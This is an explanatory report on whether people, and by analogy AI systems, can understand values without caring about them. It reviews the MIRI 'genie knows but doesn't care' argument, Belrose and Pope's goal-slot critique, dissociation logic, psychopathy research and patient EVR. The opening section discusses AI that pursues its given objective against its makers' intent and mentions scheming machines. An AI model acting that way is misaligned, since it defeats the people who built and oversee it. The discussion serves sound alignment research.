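# Knowing and Caring in the Human Brain: How People Can Understand Values They Do Not Hold

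## The question, the terms and the parts of the brain involved

People can understand a value without holding it. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how far this is possible, and neurologists have described patients who can still explain right and wrong after a brain injury but no longer act as if the difference mattered to them. Since the early 2010s, the same distinction has also been central to a dispute about whether an artificial intelligence that understood human values very well would act on them.

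One side of the dispute holds that understanding human values does not guarantee caring about them. Its best-known members are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, and its slogan, "the genie knows but doesn't care", comes from an essay by their colleague Rob Bensinger. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, interprets this to mean that the genie would understand what its makers meant but still pursue the objective they had actually given it. MIRI's own example is that people still use contraception after learning that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. Barnett thinks MIRI overestimated the difficulty of one part of the problem, so he separates three tasks: getting a machine to understand human values, obtaining an explicit function that ranks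 outcomes by those values, and getting a machine to care about the ranking. He credits GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, with real progress on the second task, but does not argue that it cares about the ranking.

Critics reply that the slogan assumes a particular kind of machine. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI researchers Belrose and Pope describe it using two terms from the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith: a "goal slot" that holds the machine's goal, and a "goal-achieving engine" that would pursue any goal in the slot equally well. Such a slot would be a goal module, a distinct part of a system that holds its goals and could change while its knowledge stayed the same. Belrose and Pope expect that ordinary training won't produce one. Engineers usually train an artificial neural network end to end, which means they adjust all its weights (the numbers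 that set how strongly one unit affects another) together against one training signal and reserve no part for goals. An engine ready for any goal would also have to carry information relevant to every goal it might receive, and couldn't use the shortcuts that suit the goal it has. Their essay argues against a different argument, about machines that secretly scheme against their makers, but the point about architecture applies here too.

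Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require a separate slot for goals. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they attribute the behaviour of AI systems to a "complex collection of drives", and hold that a system could have a concept of goodness without robustly pursuing it. The question is then whether a mind with no goal module can still understand a value without pursuing it, and the human brain is the obvious place to look. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that human behaviour also comes from a tangle of heuristics and circuits. He agrees that one can know what honesty means without being motivated by it, though he thinks that AI systems which learn such concepts early in training are likelier to end up with motives built around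 them. If people can understand a value without caring about it, even though their goals are not located in one place in the brain, then the lack of a goal module is not enough to close the gap between knowing and caring. It is harder to tell whether the same holds for artificial networks.

### Knowing a value and caring about it

Suppose an anthropologist spends two years in a village where families live by a code of honour. By the end she can state the code, say whether a new kind of insult calls for a duel or an apology, and predict which elders will disagree. She knows the value in the sense used here, which means being able to state it, apply it to new cases and predict the judgments of those who hold it. Caring about a value means being moved to act on it for its own sake, and not only as a means to something else. The anthropologist does not care about honour in this sense. She follows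 the code in the village to stay welcome, but she would never fight over an insult herself and feels no shame when her own brother lets one pass.

The anthropologist's indifference is easy to confuse with ignorance or with what philosophers call weakness of will, because all three can produce the same conduct. A tourist who offends his host by refusing a drink may care a great deal about courtesy but not know the local rule, and one sentence of explanation would change what he does. A villager who runs from a duel that he believes he owes knows the code and cares about it, and may be ashamed for years, but he is overcome by fear. A steadier nerve or a friend at his side might have helped him. Neither an explanation nor help of this kind would change the anthropologist's indifference.

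Clinicians face the same problem with patients whose behaviour has gone wrong. They cannot tell from behaviour alone which condition a patient is in, so they have to test knowledge separately and then look for signs of caring, such as regret, effort, or attempts to arrange one's life to avoid temptation. The line between weakness of will and not caring is not always sharp. A person who gives in to fear every time, and minds a little less each time, is gradually moving towards not caring, with no clear point at which he stops.

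The anthropologist is also an easy case in that she never says, in her own voice, that a man *ought* to fight. A harder case would be someone who sincerely calls an act wrong but feels no motivation to avoid it. Motivational internalists deny that such a person can exist, because they hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby at least somewhat moved to do it. On their view, the speaker must be reporting what other people call wrong. The definition of knowing above does not settle this dispute, since a person who can state a value, apply it and predict the judgments of its holders knows it whether or not the internalists are right.

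### What a dissociation can prove

Much of the human evidence comes from dissociations in people with brain injuries or disease. A dissociation is a case in which one ability suffers while another stays intact. An example would be a patient who passes every test of moral knowledge but has lost all concern for other people. Such a case would not be enough to show that the brain keeps knowledge in one place and concern in another, and that the injury hit the second place. Neuropsychologists worked out why by studying more ordinary abilities.

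Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the reasoning back to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 considered patients with damage to the temporal lobes (the parts of the brain behind the temples). These patients had trouble telling things apart by sight. Teuber thought that even if they could still do so by touch, this might show only that vision is the more fragile ability, not that the temporal lobes specialise in it. He had in mind Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Rats that had learned a complex maze did badly after losing more than 15 per cent of the cortex, wherever the damage lay, while rats that had learned a simpler maze could still run it after losing as much as half. The harder task needs more working brain, so these results don't imply that rats have separate modules for hard and easy mazes.

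Teuber therefore asked for a double dissociation, in which a second patient, with damage elsewhere, shows the opposite pattern, having lost touch but kept vision. Fragility cannot easily explain both patients. Teuber called such a pattern "conclusive proof". Davies disagrees, and treats the step from a double dissociation to separate modules as an inference to the best explanation, a kind of reasoning used throughout science, which a better explanation could overturn. The step also assumes that damage removes components without causing the rest of the system to reorganise, which is a safer assumption for an adult than for an infant.

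A double dissociation can have a better explanation than two separate systems. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. An investigator who knew nothing of anatomy might conclude that people have separate systems for digesting prawns and peanuts. In fact one system digests both, and handles them differently only in some small chemical step. The investigator can also be misled when a person works around an injury. Someone with an injured right hand may lose their handwriting but still pick fruit, because the left hand can take over the picking. An investigator who could not see the body would not guess that both tasks normally use the right hand.

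The psychologists McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, produced a double dissociation in an artificial network whose structure they knew completely. They trained a single three-layer network to form the past tenses of English verbs, both regular ones such as "liked" and exceptions. Undamaged, it got every item right. When they removed 80 per cent of its connections before training, it ended up with 75 per cent of the regular verbs and only 22 per cent of the exceptions. In another run they left the connections alone and hid the regular ending from the network 60 per cent of the time, to imitate a child who cannot hear the "d" in "loved". This version scored 38 per cent on regular verbs and 97 per cent on exceptions. The network had no module for either kind of verb, so a double dissociation does not prove that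 separate modules exist, even though McClelland and Lupyan do not offer the network as a realistic model of any child. They also recount that Plaut, in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), damaged a network that had already learned to read. Cutting one set of connections hurt abstract words more and cutting another hurt concrete words more, although the same network handled both.

If brain damage impairs one ability but spares another, and task difficulty does not explain the difference, then the two abilities depend on partly different tissue. This does not settle whether they come from two separate modules.

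A person needs some understanding of a value in order to be moved by it, so caring without any knowing is close to impossible by definition. The nearest case would be someone who flinches at another's pain but cannot state or apply any rule about it. Most of the evidence will therefore show intact knowledge with missing concern, and not the reverse. This is the weaker kind of evidence in Teuber's scheme, because concern may simply be more fragile than knowledge. But a single well-documented case of knowledge without concern would be enough to refute the universal claim that understanding guarantees caring, whatever its cause in the brain.

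### The parts of the brain

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles most perception, language, planning and storage of general knowledge. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes and links what a person knows to emotion and choice. The amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, learns which sights and sounds predict harm or reward. The striatum, near the centre of each hemisphere, helps to select actions and turn rewarded ones into habits. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors bodily states such as hunger, thirst and temperature, and triggers the behaviour and hormones that regulate them. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and regulates breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness. Its upper end, the midbrain, contains most of the neurons that release dopamine, a signalling chemical central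 to reward learning and motivation. These neurons send fibres mainly to the striatum, and also to the cortex and amygdala.

What dopamine neurons signal is one of the better-understood facts in this field. In the mid-1990s, as Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, recounts, researchers found that the firing of these cells closely follows a quantity from the mathematics of reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards that follow actions. The quantity is the reward prediction error:

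δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the current state and s′ (read "s prime") is the next one. V(s), the value of the current state, is the total reward the learner expects to follow from it, with later rewards counting for less. V(s′) is the value of the next state, r is any reward that arrives in between, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The error, δ (delta), is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The learner then moves V(s) a little in the direction of the error.

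A commuter who likes coffee is on the street, unsure whether the café is open. This state is worth 5 to her, and γ is 0.9. When she sees the lights on, she enters a state worth 10. No coffee has arrived yet, so r is 0, and δ is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5, or 4. This pleasant surprise comes from news alone. If the coffee then arrives and is worth the expected 10, with nothing further to look forward to, δ is 10 + 0 − 10, or 0. If the machine is broken, δ is −10. Haas illustrates the difference between value and reward with the grinding of coffee beans, which nobody finds rewarding but which has value because it leads to a cup.

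A man who dislikes coffee knows just as well as she does when the café opens, what it sells and how the machine works. For him r and every V are 0, so every δ is 0 too. The two have the same knowledge of the world, but the formula gives different values for them. This is only a toy version of the gap between the anthropologist and the villagers, because a system that estimates rewards does not yet care about honour or honesty for its own sake. Haas uses "caring" more loosely, for any assessment of how things are going with respect to some goal, even getting coffee.

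The formula also takes r as given. In a video game, r comes from the score, but Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that nature has no such score. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the brain has to rate it as good. How it does this is partly known for bodily needs, since the hypothalamus sends signals about them to the dopamine neurons. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn setpoints, or desired levels, for such things as financial stability and moral worth, and that whatever brings them closer to a setpoint counts as reward. Steven Byrnes, whose theory a later section covers, traces reward to largely innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

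### In what sense the brain has no goal module

Signals about value are spread widely across the brain, whereas they ought to cluster in one place if the brain had a goal slot. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) pooled recordings from 139 mice in twelve laboratories. Each mouse saw an image on the left or right of a screen and had to turn a small wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one led to a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The probes recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas. Activity related to the image appeared in a fairly narrow range of regions, whereas activity related to reward and to movement appeared across essentially the whole brain.

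However, a neuron's response to reward is weaker evidence that it encodes value than it looks. A mouse that gets water also licks and swallows, so some of the activity may have little to do with value. Slow drifts in a neuron's firing can also happen to line up with slow changes in how good an option is. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* shows that such drifts do not fully explain the signals for the value of particular actions in the striatum, the frontal cortex and the hippocampus (a region best known for memory). Reward also affects activity in the visual cortex. *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas* (2026) describes earlier experiments that paired a visual cue with a delayed reward, after which some neurons in the primary visual cortex encoded how long the wait would be.

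A simulated network gives a reason to doubt that most of these signals are copies sent out from a single region that computes value. *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles*, a paper on economic choice, describes a model in which value signals appear in every layer, and no layer comes before or after the computation of value. Later layers carry a purer and more abstract version of the signals in earlier ones. Value signals could likewise be widespread in the brain because many regions make a choice together. The model shows that this arrangement is possible, but not that the brain uses it. Recordings are also limited evidence that a region contributes to a choice, since experimenters have sometimes silenced a region that carries decision signals and seen little change in behaviour.

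Brain regions still differ in function. Hunger depends on the hypothalamus in a way that it does not depend on the visual cortex, and the philosopher Carruthers (2023) notes in *On Valence* that the networks that process the good and bad sides of experience are largely distinct. Some regions matter far more than others for motivation, and damage to them can alter it drastically. The claim that the brain has no goal module means only that no known region holds a person's goals in such a way that changing it would replace them and leave everything the person knows untouched. Beliefs and values are also not cleanly separated. Carruthers cites experiments in which wine tasted better to people who expected it to taste good, and a smell seemed worse to people who took it for body odour.

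## Psychopathy: moral knowledge with little moral concern

Psychopaths are people's most common example of someone who understands morality but is indifferent to it, and Steven Byrnes uses sociopaths this way in his theory of the brain. According to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, the French psychiatrist Philippe Pinel described the pattern in the early nineteenth century as "insanity without delirium". The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the concept its modern form in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). The people he described were charming and dishonest, felt little guilt or anxiety, and formed no lasting close relationships. Such a psychopath is like the anthropologist in the village, except that he is indifferent to his own society's code.

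Psychopaths might know less about morality than they seem to, or they might be capable of more concern than they show.

### How raters diagnose psychopathy

The main American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, does not list psychopathy as a separate disorder, as *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* notes. Researchers mostly rely on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. A trained rater interviews the person for an hour or more, usually reads their prison or hospital file, and scores 20 traits as 0, 1 or 2. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30 out of 40. The traits fall into two broad groups. Factor 1 covers superficial charm, shallow emotion and lack of remorse, while Factor 2 covers impulsiveness, early behavioural problems and an unstable, antisocial way of life.

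Callousness and lack of remorse are on the psychopathy checklist, so raters select people partly for showing little concern for others. A later finding that this group shows little concern therefore partly reflects how its members were selected. Moral knowledge is not on the checklist, so a finding that it is intact or damaged is new information.

The list also includes lying and manipulation. Most of the people in these studies are offenders, and some may hope that good answers will help them get released. Researchers therefore can't assume that participants believe what they say about right and wrong, and much of the debate about moral knowledge in psychopathy is about how to work around this problem.

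### Moral rules and mere conventions

Psychologists originally devised the moral/conventional task for children. An experimenter asks whether it is wrong to talk in class, and then whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three accept talking once the teacher permits it, but they still say hitting and hair-pulling are wrong even if the teacher allows them. In the full task, the experimenter also asks how serious each act is and why it is wrong.

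In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure hospitals, and the psychopaths largely failed to draw the distinction. Blair attributed this to a lack of empathy. A child who is upset by another child's tears learns a reason not to hit that holds even if a teacher allows hitting, whereas one who is not upset learns only that there is a rule. Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that, on this account, a psychopath sees no more reason to avoid causing suffering than to avoid parking on a double yellow line.

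However, the psychopaths tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, with or without permission. If they had thought of morality as mere convention, they should have said that hitting is fine with permission. Blair suspected that they wanted to look reformed. Levy notes that some philosophers instead conclude from the same answers that psychopaths treat every rule as a moral one. Young people with psychopathic tendencies made the reverse mistake and judged most acts permissible. It is hard to see how a lack of empathy could produce both errors.

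Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, designed a version of the test in which prisoners could not do well by calling every act wrong. They told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to sort the list. Total psychopathy score did not predict how well the prisoners did, but intelligence did, explaining 54 per cent of the variation by Levy's account. Some narrower parts of the psychopathy checklist also predicted performance, and prisoners who scored higher on its emotional traits did worse.

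Levy objects that the new instructions changed the question. Blair asked offenders for their own view, but Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked prisoners to predict what ordinary people would say. Levy compares this to an anthropologist's knowledge of a culture. Telling the prisoners that the list split evenly also made the task easier.

Despite the objection, the study is still evidence of knowledge, because knowing a value, as used here, includes predicting the judgments of people who hold it. But the objection does show that the study cannot settle whether the prisoners themselves believe that hitting is wrong.

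The task is a doubtful test of morality as a whole. Levy points out that permission can sometimes cancel a moral rule, as when boxers waive their right not to be punched. Pinching someone breaks a moral rule but is less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour.

### Dilemmas

The slogan that psychopaths know but don't care comes from *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010). The study compared 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. It classed men as psychopathic using a PCL-R threshold of 26, lower than the usual 30. Each man read 21 moral dilemmas in which harming someone would bring some benefit. Seven were impersonal, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. Fourteen were personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge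 to stop the trolley with his body.

All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and they did not differ significantly on either kind. They also gave similar answers to a questionnaire on topics such as keeping promises and not stealing. Yet a stress test that raised the hormone cortisol in the other two groups had no significant effect on the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues concluded that this kind of moral judgment does not require normal emotion, and that psychopaths "know what is right or wrong, but simply don't care."

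The dilemmas are evidence only for the first half of that sentence. The evidence for the second half is the men's crimes, their checklist scores and the cortisol result, since the study did not measure whether they would act on a moral judgment when doing so was against their own interests. The dilemmas are also an imperfect test of the first half, because each one ended with "Would you X?", a question about what a man would do rather than what is right. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites work in which psychopathic traits were associated with choosing to sacrifice one person for several, but not with judging this to be right.

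The sample was small too. In eight of the eleven dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths were more willing to cause it than the comparison groups, but the answers varied so much that the difference was not significant. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants to see whether there was a real difference that researchers had missed because their samples were small. They included dilemma studies and studies of moral reasoning based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory. Researchers using his theory might ask whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, then look at whether people justify their answers by self-interest, law or universal principle.

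Marshall and colleagues found that psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas and 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning. Both correlations were statistically significant, but psychopathy accounts for only about 2.6 per cent of the variation in dilemma answers and 1 per cent in reasoning. A correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between two groups. Cima and colleagues compared 14 psychopaths with 35 healthy men, and a comparison of that size would detect such a gap only about one time in six. Their null result is therefore compatible with the small effect in the pooled data. A 2020 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths also found little support in the research for the belief that people with high checklist scores have no conscience.

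Even this small correlation may not reflect missing knowledge. Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* that someone who would push the man off the footbridge may care a great deal about the five people on the track, or may care very little about the man. Someone who just prefers not to act would also refuse to push, and so would seem to be following the rule against killing. Their CNI model separates these possibilities by comparing people's responses to four versions of each dilemma. A moral norm forbids the act in two versions and requires it in the other two. Within each pair, the benefits of acting are greater than the harms in one version and smaller in the other.

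The model then estimates three numbers between 0 and 1 from a person's answers. C is the probability that consequences decide the answer. If they do not, N is the probability that the moral norm decides it. If neither does, I is the probability that the person chooses inaction. For a dilemma like the footbridge, in which the norm forbids the act but the benefits outweigh the costs, the probability of acting is:

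P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

When the benefits no longer outweigh the costs, the first C drops out of the formula.

Suppose one person has C = 0.4, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5, and another has C = 0.1, N = 0 and I = 0.5. Both would act in 55 per cent of cases like the footbridge, so a traditional test would give them the same score. If the benefits shrink until they no longer justify the harm, the first would act only 15 per cent of the time and the second 45 per cent. Norms have no effect on the second person's answers and consequences have hardly any, so this person is not a devoted utilitarian.

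Studies using the model have found that people with stronger psychopathic traits are less sensitive to moral norms. This fits Gawronski and Ng's view that such people accept harm in dilemmas because they mind it less. If they are right, part of the 0.16 correlation that Marshall and colleagues found for dilemmas reflects weak concern, and the deficit in moral knowledge is even smaller than the correlation suggests.

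### Accidents and other people's fear

Psychopaths' moral judgments differ more clearly in a few kinds of case. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, tested 20 psychopaths and 25 other men in a Wisconsin prison. The two groups had similar average IQs. The men read 48 short stories and rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (acceptable). In one story, Grace puts white powder in her friend's coffee. The powder is either sugar or poison, and Grace believes it is one or the other, which gives four kinds of case: intentional harm, attempted harm, accidental harm and a harmless act.

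| Type of act | Psychopaths' average rating | Other prisoners' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional harm | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Attempted harm | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Accidental harm | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| Harmless act | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The psychopaths judged accidents more leniently than the other prisoners did, but the two groups rated the other three types almost identically. Young and colleagues think most people blame Grace a little even when she could not have known about the poison, because her friend's death upsets them. They think psychopaths respond less to the death, so her innocent intention counts for more. Another possibility is that psychopaths pay less attention to information that conflicts with what they have already focused on, in this case her intention.

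The difference was of borderline statistical significance. Prisoners with intermediate checklist scores answered like the non-psychopaths, and across all 64 men, checklist score and leniency correlated at only 0.22, which was not significant. Forgiving an unforeseeable accident is arguably the more reasonable response, as Young and colleagues note, so the psychopaths' answers were not obviously mistaken.

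The emotional explanation also predicts that psychopaths will misjudge acts that cause distress more than acts that cause injury. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* tested this in members of the public rather than prisoners. People high in psychopathic traits differed from others much more in their judgments about causing fear than in their judgments about causing physical harm. Standard dilemmas ask about deaths and injuries, which people can judge by a rule, so these dilemmas may miss the judgments on which psychopaths differ most.

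### Concern that appears on request

Tests of empathy distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Adults with psychopathy can often work out what others feel, although *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* reports mixed results and some unusual brain activity in people who answered correctly. Several brain-imaging studies have tested whether psychopaths are unable to share feelings or do so only when prompted.

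In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 comparison subjects while they watched short films of hands touching affectionately or painfully. The experimenters also touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to find which brain regions responded to the real experience. Some of the same regions usually become active when people watch someone else in pain, and researchers treat this vicarious activity as a sign of empathy. The psychopathic offenders showed less of it when they simply watched the films, but the gap between the groups shrank markedly when the experimenters told them to feel with the people in the films.

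A person can follow such an instruction by thinking hard about someone else's pain, without feeling anything. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (Shane and Groat, 2018) therefore tested whether offenders could change their own emotions. The researchers scanned 67 people on probation or parole, of whom 15 scored 30 or more on the checklist. Each person saw 72 pictures, most of them unpleasant, and was told to watch naturally, increase their emotional response or decrease it. During natural watching, the high scorers showed less activity than the others in most of the brain regions involved in emotion. When told to increase their response, they showed more activity in several of these regions, as did the two lower-scoring groups. The high scorers' ratings of how strongly they felt matched their brain activity at least as well as the other participants' ratings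 matched theirs.

Both studies suggest that psychopaths have the ability, but other results do not fit. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), Decety, Chen and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 121 male prisoners, 37 of them psychopathic. The psychopaths' empathy regions responded when they imagined themselves in pain, but not when they imagined someone else in pain. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, imagining another's pain went with more activity in the ventral striatum, a region closely involved in reward. Activity in a region is weak evidence of any particular feeling, so this does not show that they enjoyed the thought.

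Not every study finds that psychopaths respond weakly during passive watching. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* found that violent films produced stronger brain activity in psychopathic offenders than in healthy men, including in the insula, a region often linked to empathy. Brain imaging therefore gives only moderate support to the idea that psychopaths have normal empathy but don't use it.

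Lindsey Drayton, Arielle Baskin-Sommers and a colleague at Yale looked for the same gap between ability and habit in a simpler task that requires no emotion. The prisoners in their 2018 study saw a picture of a room with dots on its walls and a human avatar facing one wall. *Spontaneous Perspective Taking in Humans?* explains that participants have to report quickly how many dots either they or the avatar can see. Most people are slower to count their own dots when the avatar sees a different number, as if they could not help noticing its point of view. The psychopaths showed less of this interference, but they were accurate when asked to take the avatar's perspective. Baskin-Sommers, quoted by Medical Xpress (2018), said they seem to consider other people's thoughts only when it serves a goal.

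The dot task may not measure what its inventors intended. Langton (2018) found in *I Don't See It Your Way* that the same slowing occurred when a barrier blocked the onlooker's view of the dots, which suggests that the onlooker's gaze merely draws attention to one side of the room. If so, the Yale result may show that psychopaths are harder to distract. That would fit the attention-based explanation of their judgments about accidents, but it would not be evidence about their moral concern.

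If the unused-ability interpretation is right, the results would show that psychopaths can share a feeling but that other people's distress rarely prompts them to do so. They would not show that psychopaths care. A man who tries to share someone's pain because a researcher asked him to is using empathy for another purpose, such as finishing the experiment or appearing cooperative.

### Whether the knowledge is thin

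Some philosophers deny that psychopaths know right from wrong in the full sense. They think psychopaths use moral words the way a colour-blind person uses colour words. A colour-blind person can learn that ripe tomatoes and British postboxes are red, and may go for years without making an obvious mistake. He fails only when an object is unfamiliar and he has no other clue to its colour. Similarly, a psychopath might have learned which acts other people call wrong without seeing what is wrong with them.

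This view predicts that psychopaths will do well on familiar cases and make mistakes when they have no rule to fall back on. Sorting words such as "theft" and "charity" into wrong and right should be easy for someone with thin moral knowledge, and the Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* reports that psychopaths often do this as well as anyone. The lenient ratings of accidents, the unusual judgments about fear and the poorer sorting by prisoners with the shallowest emotions are the kinds of gap the view predicts.

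This view is harder to reconcile with the judgments about Grace, who puts what she believes is poison in her friend's coffee when it is actually sugar. A prisoner is unlikely to have met that story before, and if he judged by the outcome alone, he would excuse her. The psychopaths condemned her as firmly as the other prisoners did, which required combining what she believed with what she did. They could state the rules and apply them to new cases, and the prisoners in the forced-choice study could predict ordinary judgments whatever their total psychopathy score. These abilities meet the definition of knowing a value, with gaps where the judgment depends on how a victim feels.

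Levy objects differently, suspecting that psychopaths do not believe the moral claims they repeat. He predicts that they would say so if they had no reason to make a good impression. This objection does not depend on motivational internalism, because Levy infers the lack of belief from how psychopaths answer, not from their lack of motivation. His concern is whether society should blame psychopaths for the harm they do, and he may be right that they lack the beliefs that full blame requires. But if he is right, psychopaths know values they do not hold, which supports the gap between knowing and caring.

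Someone who thinks understanding guarantees caring could still say that psychopaths do not fully understand morality. If full understanding includes being moved by other people's suffering, then it guarantees caring by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. If it is some further piece of knowledge, the defender of this view should be able to say what test would show that psychopaths lack it. Tests so far have found only small differences in judgment between psychopaths and other people, which seem far too small to explain the large differences in conduct.

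### Whether psychopathy is one condition

Two people can reach the same total on the checklist with different traits. Four of the twenty traits concern shallow or missing moral emotion: lack of remorse, shallow affect, callousness and failure to accept responsibility. They contribute at most 8 of the 40 points, so a man could score zero on all four and still pass the threshold with 32. Few people have such a profile, because the traits tend to go together, but a reckless, hot-tempered offender who feels remorse afterwards could have a milder version of it. His case would be closer to weakness of will than to indifference, in the terms of the previous section. Young and colleagues warn that the antisocial behaviour behind a high score can have several causes.

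Mixing such people together could hide real effects. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different parts of the checklist go with opposite choices in moral dilemmas, so these associations can cancel out in the total score. This may explain the weak correlations in the pooled data. A null result for the total score therefore does not show that every high scorer has normal moral knowledge. In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, some parts of the checklist were predictive although the total score was not.

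Comparing studies is also difficult. Cima and colleagues used a lower threshold for psychopathy than Young and colleagues, who studied only white prisoners because some earlier findings had not held for African-American prisoners. Age also seems to matter. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), younger offenders with psychopathic traits show a wider range of unusual moral attitudes than adults do. Their attitudes may improve with age, or they may just learn which answers people like to hear.

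The mixture weakens general statements such as "psychopaths know right from wrong", but some psychopaths may still know and not care. To confirm this, researchers would have to find people who pass demanding tests of moral knowledge but respond weakly to others' suffering when nobody prompts them. Most studies report group averages and measure only one of the two, so they rarely identify such people. The study of dilemmas by Cima and colleagues comes closest because it measured both judgment and emotional response in the same men, but it measured their response to stress, not to another person's pain.

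Another problem is that signs of psychopathy usually appear in childhood, so nobody knows what these men's judgments or feelings would have been without the disorder. They may have learned moral rules in an unusual way, which could explain both the weaknesses in their moral knowledge and their lack of concern. A clearer test would need people who had ordinary moral feelings for decades and then lost them after brain damage, as in acquired sociopathy.

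## Adults whose conduct changes after prefrontal damage

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR, who had lived prudently and responsibly until a brain operation at 35. According to *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, he had been the comptroller of a home-building firm, a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. Eslinger and Damasio called his later condition "acquired sociopathy", a lasting change towards irresponsible or callous conduct after brain damage in someone who had behaved normally before.

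### Patient EVR

Damasio describes EVR in *Descartes' Error* (1994) under the name "Elliot". EVR developed severe headaches and could no longer concentrate, and his doctors found a tumour the size of a small orange pressing both frontal lobes upwards from below. Surgeons removed the tumour and the frontal tissue it had damaged. He lost more tissue on the right side, and most of the loss was in the vmPFC. The areas that control movement and language survived.

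After the operation, EVR needed prompting to get ready for work. When sorting a client's documents, he might spend the whole day reading one of them, or an afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date or size. He ignored advice from colleagues, and his employers dismissed him. He went into business with a disreputable partner despite friends' warnings and lost all his savings. Two marriages ended in divorce. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more, according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*.

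Officials refused EVR disability payments because several professionals had declared his mind intact, and his test results supported them. His IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, language and attention were normal. Damasio expected him to fail at least the few tests sensitive to frontal damage. In one of these, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the examiner changes the rule without warning. Most patients with frontal damage keep using the old rule, but EVR completed all six rounds within 70 cards. He also made sensible guesses at questions such as how many giraffes live in New York City, and his answers to a standard personality questionnaire were normal.

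In a 1991 study, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio then tested EVR's social and moral knowledge directly. He did about as well as healthy people at thinking of ways to respond to social problems, foreseeing the likely consequences and reasoning about moral dilemmas. He also scored in the normal range on a cartoon test of predicting what will happen next in a social scene. These abilities cover most of what this report means by knowing a society's values.

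Damasio noticed only later how little EVR seemed to feel. EVR described the ruin of his life calmly, like a spectator, and Damasio had the impression that the story pained him more than it pained EVR. Unlike the villager who runs from the duel, EVR showed no distress, so weakness of will describes his condition poorly. He also differed from the anthropologist, who lacks concern for one code but manages her own life well, because he neglected his own interests along with his obligations to other people.

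The famous earlier case of Phineas Gage is weaker evidence. Gage, a railway foreman, reportedly stopped caring about his commitments after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull in 1848. However, Loring and Meador note that the first newspaper report described him as in full possession of his reason, and *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* places his changes in behaviour in the acute phase after the accident.

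### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that good decisions depend on bodily feelings learned from past outcomes. Suppose a man who once lost money to a charming stranger receives a similar offer. He first recognises the kind of situation. His vmPFC has stored a link between such offers and the state his body was in when the earlier one went wrong, perhaps a racing heart and a tight stomach. The link now reactivates something like that state. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, the feeling often arises without the body changing, because the brain can simulate the bodily state, a shortcut Damasio calls the "as-if body loop". The feeling marks investing as a bad option. The man then rejects it at once or examines it much more closely, and chooses among the remaining options.

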